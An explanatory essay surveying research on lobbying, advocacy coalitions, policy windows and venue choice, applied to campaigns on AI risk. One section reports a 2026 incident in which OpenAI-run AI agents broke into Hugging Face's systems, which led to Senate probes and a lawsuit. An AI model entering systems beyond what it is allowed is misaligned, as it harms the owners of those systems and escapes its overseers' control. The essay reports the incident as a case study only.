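# How outside groups influence policy: what research on lobbying, advocacy coalitions and expert communities offers advocates on AI risk

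## What the research studies and what counts as influence

Outside groups are organisations and networks that try to influence policy but have no formal power to decide it. They include companies, unions, charities, professional bodies and loose networks of experts, which ask officials to pass laws, block them or change their wording. Political scientists have studied for decades how such groups get officials to listen and whether this affects policy.

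People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have only recently begun trying to influence policy. Some want governments to require safety tests for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and others want developers to report serious accidents. Researchers have had little time to study these campaigns, so most of the useful evidence comes from older fights over issues such as health care, trade and the environment, mostly in the United States and the European Union.

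Lobbying research starts with a single group and its contacts. Researchers use lobbyist registers and records of campaign donations, meetings and votes, usually to find out whether contact with an official changed what the official did, often within a single legislative session.

Research on advocacy coalitions, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier began in the 1980s, covers longer periods. Researchers typically follow a coalition for a decade or more and ask why policy in its area changed or stayed the same. They study it within a policy subsystem, meaning the people and organisations regularly involved in one policy area, such as water pollution. Members of a coalition share core policy beliefs and coordinate over years. They can include legislators, agency staff, scientists and journalists as well as lobbyists.

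Research on epistemic communities studies networks of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging claims and a policy aim. Peter Haas, who gave the idea its standard form in the early 1990s, asked when governments facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to such a network and adopt its account of the problem.

A researcher's unit of analysis affects what they can find. Suppose a legislature requires safety tests for AI models. A lobbying scholar would count the meetings before the vote, while a coalition scholar would ask who had spent the previous ten years building support. A scholar of expert communities would ask where legislators got the idea that tests work. Even if the meetings changed nothing, the long coalition effort or the spread of expert ideas may still explain the law.

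### How a law or a rule gets made

In the United States, only a member of Congress can introduce a federal bill. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely controls whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills die there without a vote. A bill that gets out of committee goes to the full House of Representatives or Senate, and both chambers must pass the same text. Most bills in the Senate also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can stop them. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Failure at any of these points leaves the status quo (the policy already in force) in place, so a group that wants to prevent change needs to win at only one of them.

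Many statutes set a general duty and leave an agency to write the details in a rule. The agency normally publishes a draft, anyone may submit written comments, and the agency must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version. A White House office reviews the more important rules, and opponents can ask a court to strike a rule down. A valid rule binds companies just as a statute does.

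In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member governments sit, amend the proposal and must agree on one text. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle that text in closed meetings, and no president can veto it. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write its own law to achieve the directive's goal.

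An outside group in Washington can look for a sponsor among the 535 voting members of Congress, while one in Brussels has to get its idea into the Commission's draft or wait for the amendments. Political scientists call any body that can decide an issue a "venue", a term that also covers US states, agencies, courts and treaty conferences.

### Access, success and influence

Suppose a small charity wants a state law requiring frontier AI developers to report serious safety incidents. Its staff meet the chair of the relevant committee, which gives the charity access, meaning a hearing from someone who can affect a decision. The bill later passes in the form the charity wanted. This counts as success because the outcome matches the group's preference.

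Neither fact establishes influence, which is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the group's action. The chair may have drafted the bill and confirmed there were enough votes to pass it before the first meeting. In that case, the law would have been the same without the charity's involvement.

A group can also lose and still have influence. Suppose the legislature had been about to ban reporting duties permanently, and the charity's objections got the ban cut to two years.

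Access is the easiest of these to count, since calendars and visitor logs record it. Researchers can measure success by comparing the group's position with the final outcome. Measuring influence requires knowing what would have happened if the group had done nothing, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore often measure success and then argue, with varying care, that influence produced it.

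*The lobbying success of citizen and economic groups*, a study based on survey data from Denmark and the UK, separates influence over which problems get attention from influence over the decisions meant to solve them. Scholars have tended to describe economic groups as insiders who work on decisions, and citizen groups as outsiders who work on the agenda. A campaign could put AI accidents on front pages and still have no say over the text of the law that follows. A researcher who makes this distinction would not count that campaign as a plain failure, though survey answers cannot supply the missing comparison either.

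### Why influence is hard to detect

*Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) reviews the many obstacles to measuring what lobbying causes. The hardest to overcome is that groups choose whom to approach.

Groups choose which legislators to lobby, so comparing the votes of those they lobbied with the votes of those they didn't can overstate or understate their influence. Researchers call this the selection problem. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a group visits the 50 who already like its bill, and 45 of them vote yes. Of the 50 it doesn't visit, 15 vote yes. The gap between 90% and 30% looks like enormous influence, but the visits may have had no effect. If the group instead visits only 20 undecided members and ten vote yes, the visits appear to lose votes, even if they won over all ten, because nearly all the group's supporters vote yes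 without a visit. A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the estimate look more precise without reducing the bias.

*Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) examined which interest groups lobby which members of the US Congress, comparing the ideology of groups, members and voters on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Conservative groups tended to lobby legislators from conservative districts, and the estimated effects on votes were modest. A match between a conservative group's contacts and conservative votes could therefore easily reflect the districts' ideology rather than the group's influence. The study used campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so its data would not capture a charity that lobbies but doesn't donate.

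Another difficulty is that opposing groups can cancel each other out. The economist Gary Becker modelled this in 1983, and Egerod and Junk tested his model in *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process* (2022). In the model, two camps want opposite outcomes, and each decides how hard to lobby based on what the other is doing. If reformers become more effective, perhaps by recruiting more groups or a more varied set of them, they lobby harder. Opponents who can respond will lobby harder too, and the balance barely changes. If the opponents have run out of money or cannot adjust in time, the reformers gain an advantage.

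A toy calculation (not theirs) shows how opponents' responses can shrink the measured effect of reformers' efforts. Let policy move by $\beta(a-b)$, where $a$ is the reformers' effort, $b$ is their opponents' effort and $\beta$ is the effect of one unit of effort. If the opponents match nine-tenths of whatever the reformers do, then $b = 0.9a$ and policy moves by only $0.1\beta a$. A researcher who recorded only the reformers' effort would report a tenth of the effect that a unit of effort has when opponents don't respond. This smaller estimate is the right one for reformers deciding whether to spend more, since their opponents will respond, but not for deciding whether to give up, since their opponents may well continue even if the reformers stop.

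Egerod and Junk looked for this interdependence in policy outcomes on 50 issues in five European countries, the earnings of US lobbying firms, and decisions on antidumping duties (punitive tariffs on imports that officials judge to be unfairly cheap) in 19 member countries of the World Trade Organization. They used spatial econometrics, which lets one actor's result depend on its neighbours' results, and treated rivals as neighbours. In all three settings, whatever made one side more successful reduced the success of its opponents. The pattern is plainest among the lobbying firms. When a client paid one firm more, the client's other firms received less. The European policy outcomes are harder to read as cause and effect, because allies were not assigned to camps at random and a cause that is already winning may attract more of them.

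Some influence leaves almost no record. A company persuades a committee chair not to schedule a bill, so there is no vote and no amendment. Or an official who expects a fight with an industry never drafts a proposal, without anyone having to lobby. A dataset of votes misses both. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies connect lobbying to the final fate of bills, partly because few legislatures systematically publish which groups lobbied on which bill. They studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, whose records show the positions that groups take on proposals. Such records let researchers study bills that die without a vote, but not proposals that were never introduced.

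### Decades of null results, and what changed

For a long time, researchers found little evidence of lobbyists' power. In 2013 the political scientist David Lowery listed possible reasons for these null results. The difficulties of selection, opposition and hidden agendas explain part of the pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

Lobbying often fails. *Lobbying and policy change* covers 98 issues, and 60% of the campaigns on them did not change policy. Groups also lobby for reasons that do not depend on winning, such as showing their members that they are fighting and learning early what officials are planning.

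Researchers may also have been measuring the wrong behaviour. Many studies test whether legislators vote differently after contact with a lobbyist, which makes sense if lobbyists buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to carefully selected legislators. If those legislators are already allies, their votes will not change, and a study of votes will find no effect. Lobbying would instead affect how much work the allies get done, such as drafting amendments and calling colleagues.

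In a small legislature, a study can also fail to find a statistically significant effect even when lobbying decided the outcome. Suppose a researcher could randomly assign 50 of 100 senators to be lobbied on a bill that about half the Senate supported. The margin of error on the difference in support between the two groups would be about 20 percentage points either way. If the campaign won over three of the 50 senators it lobbied, support in that group would rise by six points, far too little to distinguish from chance, but those three votes would turn a 49–51 defeat into a 52–48 win.

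Garlick, Junk and Brown (2025), in *How Lobbying Matters*, a review of the newer research, argue that the gap between public suspicion and scholarly findings has closed within the last decade. They credit better methods for separating cause from coincidence, better data, and attention to more than one venue. In their account, lobbying works in three ways: lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, persuade officials to change their positions by giving them information, and get their way more often when they mobilise citizens or assemble coalitions.

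It now looks hard to dispute that groups sometimes have influence. But the individual studies provide more uneven evidence for the different pathways than the review's conclusion suggests.

In the exchange pathway, it is important to distinguish access from influence. Money may buy a meeting, but showing that the meeting changed a decision requires separate evidence. Serlin and You estimate modest effects on votes, which is a reason not to assume that access leads to influence. The pathway is also of limited use to many advocates on AI risk, because the most common type of US charity cannot legally donate to candidates.

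The case for mobilisation and coalitions fits Egerod and Junk's European results, in which one camp's strengths came at the other's expense. This route is more promising for groups without money. But winners also attract allies, which makes it hard to tell whether coalitions cause success. The effects of adding more groups and more letters from voters also need to be tested separately.

Most expert advocates hope to persuade policymakers with information, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. Garlick and colleagues conclude from the newer research that information from lobbyists does change the positions policymakers take. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two US state legislatures that found no effect of lobbyists' expertise on legislators' positions. These experiments are the cleaner test because random assignment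 removes the selection problem, but they are also narrow because they relied on public measures of where legislators stood. A legislator who was always going to support a bill can still rewrite one of its definitions after a good briefing, and a record of positions would not show that change.

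## Judging the odds, the moment and the venue

A group deciding whether to start a campaign needs to know how often attempts to change policy work. Famous victories are a poor guide, since people remember them partly because they were unusual. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists got a better estimate in *Lobbying and policy change* by picking their issues at random.

### What happened to 98 issues in Washington

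For *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008), researchers carried out 315 interviews between 1999 and 2002. They chose organisations from the disclosure reports that US lobbying organisations have to file, so the busiest were the most likely to be chosen. They asked a staff lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to how much the government pays clinical social workers for treating nursing-home residents. The researchers followed each issue through two Congresses, about four years.

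| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy stayed the same on 58 of the issues in *Lobbying and policy change*, or 60%. The publisher's synopsis reports this as 60% of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy, a claim that is often quoted, but many of the lobbyists working on those issues were defending existing policy and got what they wanted. On 22 issues, rival groups wanted different changes and worked against one another, so they could not all succeed. A single challenger's chance of success was therefore lower than 40%, the share of issues on which policy changed. In the team's statistical model, a typical challenger has about a 24% chance of at least partial success within two years, provided the president's administration isn't defending the status quo.

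The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, was more optimistic about the same result, calling 40% an astonishing success rate given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. That judgment is fair for lobbyists choosing among live issues but too generous for someone with a new idea, because the sample left out proposals that lobbyists had already dropped because they thought them hopeless.

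Persistence helps, though less than the table first suggests. Policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues in the first two years (31%), but on only ten of the remaining 68 in the next two (15%), perhaps because the easier issues were settled first. On 62 issues, advocates were working before the first two-year period began and were still working after it ended, so a group that budgets for only one session will probably fail.

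The administration mattered more than any other actor the team measured. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them. These estimates are based on few cases (the administration pushed for change on 12 issues and defended the status quo on 18), and presidents may choose issues on which they expect to win. Still, if an advocate can find out only one thing before starting, it should probably be where the White House stands.

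### Why a weak link between money and change doesn't make money harmless

The team also compared the competing sides' resources on each issue. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time, both close to chance. Telephone companies, for example, led a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone calls. They lost despite having money, nearly 100 allied groups and no organised opposition.

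Part of the explanation is that rich groups usually lobby alongside poorer ones. Everyone on a side gets the same result, which weakens any correlation between a group's wealth and its success. In an article on the same 98 issues, Mahoney and co-authors conclude that officials respond to the overall structure of the conflict rather than to one group's resources. Rich groups also attract rich opponents. The team found only 19 issues on which one side had a large advantage in resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where challengers had that advantage, and stayed the same on six of the seven where defenders had it.

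According to the synopsis, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The share is small because many other things affect outcomes, but resources can still improve a campaign's chances substantially. In the team's model, a challenger that moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources, relative to its opponents, raised its chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, the advantage for challengers had disappeared.

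There is a deeper reason not to conclude that money is harmless. Existing policy is the result of earlier fights, and the groups that were strong in those fights have already won much of what they wanted. Baumgartner puts this as simple algebra. Suppose policy at time $t$ is the balance of power $W_t$ plus some chance, $e_t$:

$$P_t = W_t + e_t$$

The change in policy from one period to the next is then

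$$P_{t+1} - P_t = (W_{t+1} - W_t) + (e_{t+1} - e_t).$$

Over four years the balance of power hardly changes, so the first bracket is close to zero and only chance is left. A researcher who compared money with policy change would find no relationship, even though power fully explains policy's average position in this model.

Student loans were a real case. When the team was writing, students borrowed from private banks while the federal government guaranteed repayment, so the banks collected fees without carrying the risk. They could have lost the next amendment and still kept an excellent deal. (Congress ended new lending of this kind in 2010.)

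The algebra assumes that policy has had time to catch up with power. That is plausible for most of the 98 issues, since two-thirds of them had a history of lobbying, but much less so for frontier AI, where governments are still writing the first rules. Money could shape those rules without any earlier victories to hide its effect, so advocates on AI risk should be wary of taking comfort from the coin-flip results.

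The team's findings about framing need the same care. Of 98 issues, they found four on which a new way of describing the problem had taken hold, and only one of those was a complete reframing. Lobbyists had good reasons not to try, since officials who knew the subject could spot what a new argument left out, and a lobbyist who returned with a different story every few months would lose credibility. But the team could not study how issues were first framed, and four years is too short to catch slow shifts such as the growing attention to wrongful convictions in the death penalty debate. The result is a reason to doubt that a new slogan will rescue a stalled bill, but it is little guide to a subject like AI risk, which many legislators are still learning to describe.

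### Washington and Brussels

*Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney, 2007) compares advocates' success in the two political systems, using interviews with 149 advocates working on a random sample of 47 issues. The nature of the issue predicted success much better than the political system did. Where the systems differed, US outcomes tended to be winner-take-all and to favour wealthier businesses, while in the EU more advocates got part of what they wanted. Mahoney links this difference to the American combination of direct elections and private campaign finance.

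The blogger cainhillier, in *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, reports that 81% of US advocates defending the status quo had some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. Mahoney's abstract doesn't include these percentages, so they depend on the blogger's reading of the data, as well as on advocates' own reports of their success. The direction of the difference agrees with the evidence from the 98 issues, but the figures can support little more than that.

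cainhillier also reports that 60% of US lobbyists working on niche issues fully achieved their goals, compared with 7% on issues that affected the whole system. The share fell from 40% on issues with no press coverage to zero on those with more than 50 news stories. Baumgartner's team found no significant relationship between the attention an issue received and whether policy changed. Both findings could be right, since a prominent issue may well end in a law that gives nobody everything they asked for. For AI advocates this is an argument for asking for something narrow, such as a standard form for reporting incidents, even when the public debate is about the future of the whole technology.

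In Brussels, the real bargaining happens before the official proposal, because a policy the Commission proposes "almost always becomes law", as Mahoney explains in the Batten School's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*. A group that wants to kill a proposal after publication will usually have to settle for amendments, a much weaker position than opponents of a bill have in Congress.

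Success is also harder to measure when most fights end in compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory (2015), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected to research that placed positions and outcomes in Brussels on a single scale from 0 to 100. A proposal can attract hundreds of amendments, and a company may lose on the main provision but win an exemption worth far more to it.

From the Heart of Europe's *November Books 6) Brussels versus the Beltway*, a review of Mahoney's later book, recounts the book's finding that lobbyists who mobilised mass public support tended to fail, in both Washington and Brussels. The reviewer, who works in this field, suspects that groups go public when they have already lost the argument among insiders. If so, these groups were already in a weak position when they began campaigning, and their failure is weak evidence about whether campaigning helps.

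### What each extra decision costs

Most of the advantage of the status quo comes from the number of places where a proposal can die. Suppose a bill has to survive five decisions in a row, perhaps a committee vote and a floor vote in each chamber and then the president's signature, and has a 70% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, its overall chance is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

Even if each of five independent decisions has a 70% chance of going a bill's way, the bill fails about five times out of six. Removing one decision raises its chance of passing from $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$ to $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, an increase of about two-fifths.

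When some of the decisions a bill must survive are harder to win than others, it matters a lot which one advocates remove. Suppose a bill faces five decisions. Four each have a 90% chance of going its way, but a hostile committee chair leaves the fifth at 20%, so the bill has a 13% chance overall. Making one of the easy votes certain raises this to only 15%, while finding a route around the chair raises it to 66%. A group that spends its time with friendly offices because those meetings go well may be neglecting the decision that most limits the bill's chances.

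In practice, the decisions are linked because officials watch one another. *Lobbying and policy change* compares the process to a fad, in which others join once a few important people seem to be moving. Suppose each of the five decisions has a 90% chance of going the bill's way in half of all years and a 50% chance in the other half. The average is still 70%, but the bill now has a 59% chance in a good year and a 3% chance in a bad one. With numbers like these, the choice of year matters more than almost anything a lobbyist can do within it.

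### Recognising a good moment

The standard account of good moments to push for a policy is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address, often because of an accident or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the national mood.

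A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials receptive. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, then have to join a problem to a proposal while the politics allow it. Windows often close quickly because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough, so an entrepreneur who starts drafting a proposal only when the window opens is likely to be late.

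Kingdon called the slow preparation "softening up", and one of the 98 issues shows what it can involve. Advocates for deaf people and speech specialists spent about a decade asking Congress to fund hearing tests for newborns. They argued throughout that finding a hearing problem at birth is much better than finding it at school. Congress eventually put a programme into a larger bill, which led to 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. The advocates regarded this as a start.

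The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that windows are much easier to recognise afterwards. A law's passage is taken to show that the window was open, while its failure can be explained either by a closed window or by the lack of anyone skilful enough to use an open one. This makes the theory hard to refute and of limited use for forecasting. It is more useful for scheduled windows, such as a programme due for renewal, a new administration or the annual US defence bill, because a group can have its text ready in advance.

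In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy in an area stays nearly the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at once, so most policies continue under the specialists who run them. When an issue does get legislators' attention, it is usually because people have become convinced that the existing policy is seriously wrong, so legislators have little reason to stop at a small adjustment.

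Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s a single congressional committee, a friendly agency and the industry ran the policy together, and the public mostly saw the technology as progress. Critics later took their safety concerns to licensing hearings, courts and other committees, and by the end of the 1970s US utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Rising costs were also a major reason.

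The 98 issues fit the pattern fairly well. Policy changed on 40 of them, and 27 of those changes were significant. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted sulphur in petrol by 90% after research showed that this would reduce pollution more than other options. These figures call for some caution because the team judged for themselves which changes were significant, and a sample of lobbyists' current concerns probably misses many small technical adjustments.

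Opponents can also reverse a large change. Unions had pressed for years for rules to prevent workplace strain injuries, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. A Republican Congress revoked them shortly after George W. Bush took office, before they had gone into effect. A large win at the very end of a friendly administration may be worth less than a smaller one earlier.

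Advocates on AI risk often expect an accident to open a policy window. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or could have done, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The book uses records such as congressional hearings to compare what happened to the agenda after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

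Disasters attracted attention, but what followed depended on who was already organised. Scientists and engineers had been pressing for earthquake safety, and they used each new earthquake to argue for prevention. No comparable group pressed for hurricane safety, and Congress mostly talked about relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Draft legislation and supporters already existed before the tanker ran aground. These are a few cases from one country, and we can't know what Congress would have done without the spill, but they are consistent with Kingdon's point about the value of preparing early.

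### Choosing where to fight

If one body is blocking a proposal, advocates can sometimes take it to another. When Congress dropped a provision to help African countries get cheap generic AIDS drugs, its supporters got the same thing from President Clinton by executive order, despite the drug companies' resources. This route required fewer decisions. But a later president can usually revoke an order alone, whereas repealing a statute requires another act of Congress.

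The campaign against landmines is the best-known example of a change of venue in international politics. Six charities launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were already discussing mines under a UN weapons convention. The convention's review conference met in 1995 and 1996 and worked by consensus, so any participating state could hold up an agreement. In May 1996 the conference tightened the rules on how armies could use mines but did not ban them.

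Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. When the meeting ended in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Axworthy had become what lobbyists call a champion, an official who devotes their own time and reputation to a proposal. When negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997, they could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

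A rough calculation shows how much the voting rule can matter. Suppose 50 states are negotiating and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting a ban. Under consensus, the chance of agreement is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Under a two-thirds rule, agreement is almost certain, even though each state is no more likely to accept the ban. In practice, governments' decisions affect one another, and Ottawa also selected for willing governments from the start, so the real difference between the forums was less clear-cut than this.

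The drawback was that the most reluctant states, including the United States, Russia and China, did not join. The treaty still achieved a lot, because many of its members had used, made or stored mines and agreed to destroy their stocks. But it has proved less secure than it once looked. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving.

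This trade-off is worse for frontier AI. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so a treaty without those two countries would leave most of the risk in place. A coalition of willing governments could still agree on testing standards or set conditions for access to their markets, but it could not remove a large share of the danger without the great powers' consent, as the mine treaty did. Advocates could also turn to state legislatures, including the one in California, where several of the leading developers are based.

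### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The AI safety summits show how quickly a promising venue can change. The UK government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. ChatGPT was nearly a year old, and prominent researchers had publicly warned that spring that AI might threaten human survival. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

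The subject had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and public benefits. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and the UK declined to sign the final statement, which dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI. Days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

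In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed while the problem remained. Voters had replaced the governments in London and Washington, and European leaders had become more worried about falling behind economically. The policy stream was, if anything, fuller than before, since an international panel of experts had published its first full report on AI safety a few weeks earlier, but safety still did not stay at the top of the agenda. Because many things changed at once over a single series of meetings, this case cannot show which mattered most.

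The shift was easy because the summits had no permanent secretariat or fixed mandate, and each host chose the theme. Advocates who had persuaded one government to convene a meeting on catastrophic risk had no influence over the next host. The testing institute lasted best. It had staff and a budget, and it kept working under its new name. A small permanent office is probably more useful to advocates than a stronger paragraph in a declaration.

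### Did the Hugging Face break-in open a window?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026) reports that on 3 August a House cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He had written to Altman on 9 September citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). OpenAI had until 1 October to hand over documents and answer 16 questions (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). Other senators sent separate questions, which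 ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026) took as a sign of growing concern in Washington about AI escaping human control.

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. This looks like an example of Kingdon's policy stream, because a senator who needed to explain why one breach mattered found an argument that others had already made. It doesn't show that the warnings caused the inquiry, since Hawley might have investigated OpenAI anyway.

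Outside groups acted in the same weeks. On 29 September, the day before a Senate hearing on the threat, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission and is not asking for damages, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

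At the hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Altman had declined an invitation to appear. The event had focused the senators on the same subject, but they disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

These steps are good evidence that the break-in got attention in several venues, but none of them changes a law by itself. The courts may produce the first binding result, since a judge can issue an order against OpenAI without waiting for Congress. That order would not bind OpenAI's competitors, though, unless the ruling set a wider precedent.

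The incident only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and caused harm, but the damage was to computer systems, which is less striking in pictures than an oil-covered coast, and important details came out weeks later. It resembles the oil spill more than the hurricanes in that organised groups were ready to use it, though their opponents were ready too. cainhillier expects the White House to keep favouring light regulation until 2028. If that is right, the 6% figure for challengers facing a hostile administration is a sobering comparison, though it comes from a different political era.

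It is too early to say whether the window is open. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and fewer than five months have passed since July. Another hearing would be less informative than a committee vote on bill text, a Republican and a Democrat willing to sponsor it together, or a change in the administration's position. If a law passes, researchers will still need to find out whether its text existed before the break-in and how many of its supporters had already made up their minds.

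## Mapping coalitions and choosing allies

Many of the groups that reacted to the Hugging Face break-in had formed their opinions of AI companies long before it. Political scientists who study advocacy coalitions would expect this. In their account, people enter a policy fight with beliefs that rarely change, join others who share them, and interpret new events to fit. Knowing what a possible ally believes helps an advocate guess whether it will still be an ally after the current bill passes or fails.

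Sabatier set out the Advocacy Coalition Framework in a 1988 article and developed it with another political scientist, Hank Jenkins-Smith. They wanted to explain policy change and to learn what scientific information contributes to a long dispute.

### What coalition members believe

A map of coalitions has to start with one policy subsystem, since an organisation can have different allies on different subjects. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, recommends finding a subsystem's boundary by looking at the institutions through which people deal with one another. Zafonte and Sabatier treated US car pollution as separate from air pollution in general because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own agency offices and mostly different industry groups.

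Frontier AI is harder to define as a subsystem. In a mature subsystem, specialists have tried to influence policy for a long time, and agencies, interest groups and research institutes have well-established units devoted to the subject. Few such units for frontier AI are more than a few years old, and the subject overlaps with employment, trade and child protection. Most of the evidence on coalitions comes from older subsystems, so predictions that coalitions will be stable may be less reliable for frontier AI.

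Sabatier sorts people's beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the relative importance of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper role of government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and apply them to every policy area. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem and concern matters such as how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should have authority over it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a programme's budget or the cause of a problem in one town.

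In AI policy, a general distrust of government is a deep core belief. The view that developers should not be the only judges of whether their models are safe is a policy core belief. Whether developers should report an incident within 15 days or 30 is a secondary matter, and most people would compromise on the deadline long before they compromised on who judges safety. Deep core beliefs do not fully determine someone's policy positions, though. Some conservatives who usually prefer markets support strict rules on water pollution because they accept that polluters harm others. An advocate who rules out allies by party will miss people like this.

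Opponents can also agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, people who wanted to develop land and people who wanted to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

People protect their core beliefs by discounting evidence against them, so two sides can read the same report and move further apart. Part of this can happen even without faulty reasoning. Suppose a safety group reports that a model is dangerous. Two legislators each start with a 50% belief that it is, and both think the group would publish such a report 90% of the time if the danger were real. They disagree only about $q$, the chance that the group would publish it even if the model were safe. After reading the report, each should believe in the danger with probability

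$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+q}.$$

A legislator who trusts the group and sets $q$ at 0.1 moves to 90%. One who thinks the group always raises the alarm, and sets $q$ at 0.8, moves only to 53%. A second report from the same group would do little to change the sceptic's estimate, while a similar finding from someone the sceptic trusts could change it a lot.

People also remember defeats better than victories. As a result, they tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are, which Sabatier and co-authors named the "devil shift". The devil shift makes allies stick together, because the consequences of losing seem so serious, but it also makes them less willing to talk to the other side.

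The political scientist Edella Schlager pointed out in 1995 that shared beliefs do not prove that people work together, and researchers have since tried to measure coordination directly. Christopher Weible asked people involved in California's marine protected areas which organisations they sought to coordinate with, and found that they mostly chose those that shared their policy core beliefs. Recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem, and they coordinated separately.

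Researchers also disagree about how much beliefs matter compared with self-interest. In studies of offshore oil leasing, self-interest mattered more for organisations with an economic stake than for those built around a cause. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) describes how self-interest and wider social goals interacted to change a long-stable policy area. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) proposes that emotional attachment can tie people to a coalition before their beliefs line up. If so, some members will stay for reasons that a list of policy positions would not show.

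### When opponents learn from each other

Members of rival coalitions sometimes change their minds. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt list the conditions that should make this more likely. Conflict should be moderate, because neither side pays attention when it is very low and both sides spend their effort defending themselves when it is very high. Each side needs enough technical expertise to argue about the evidence, and the dispute should not set one side's core beliefs directly against the other's.

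A forum works best if it is prestigious enough that experts from both sides feel they have to attend, and if professional standards govern the discussion. Learning should also be easier when the question has accepted data and theory behind it, and when it concerns nature rather than society, because natural systems don't change their behaviour to influence the debate.

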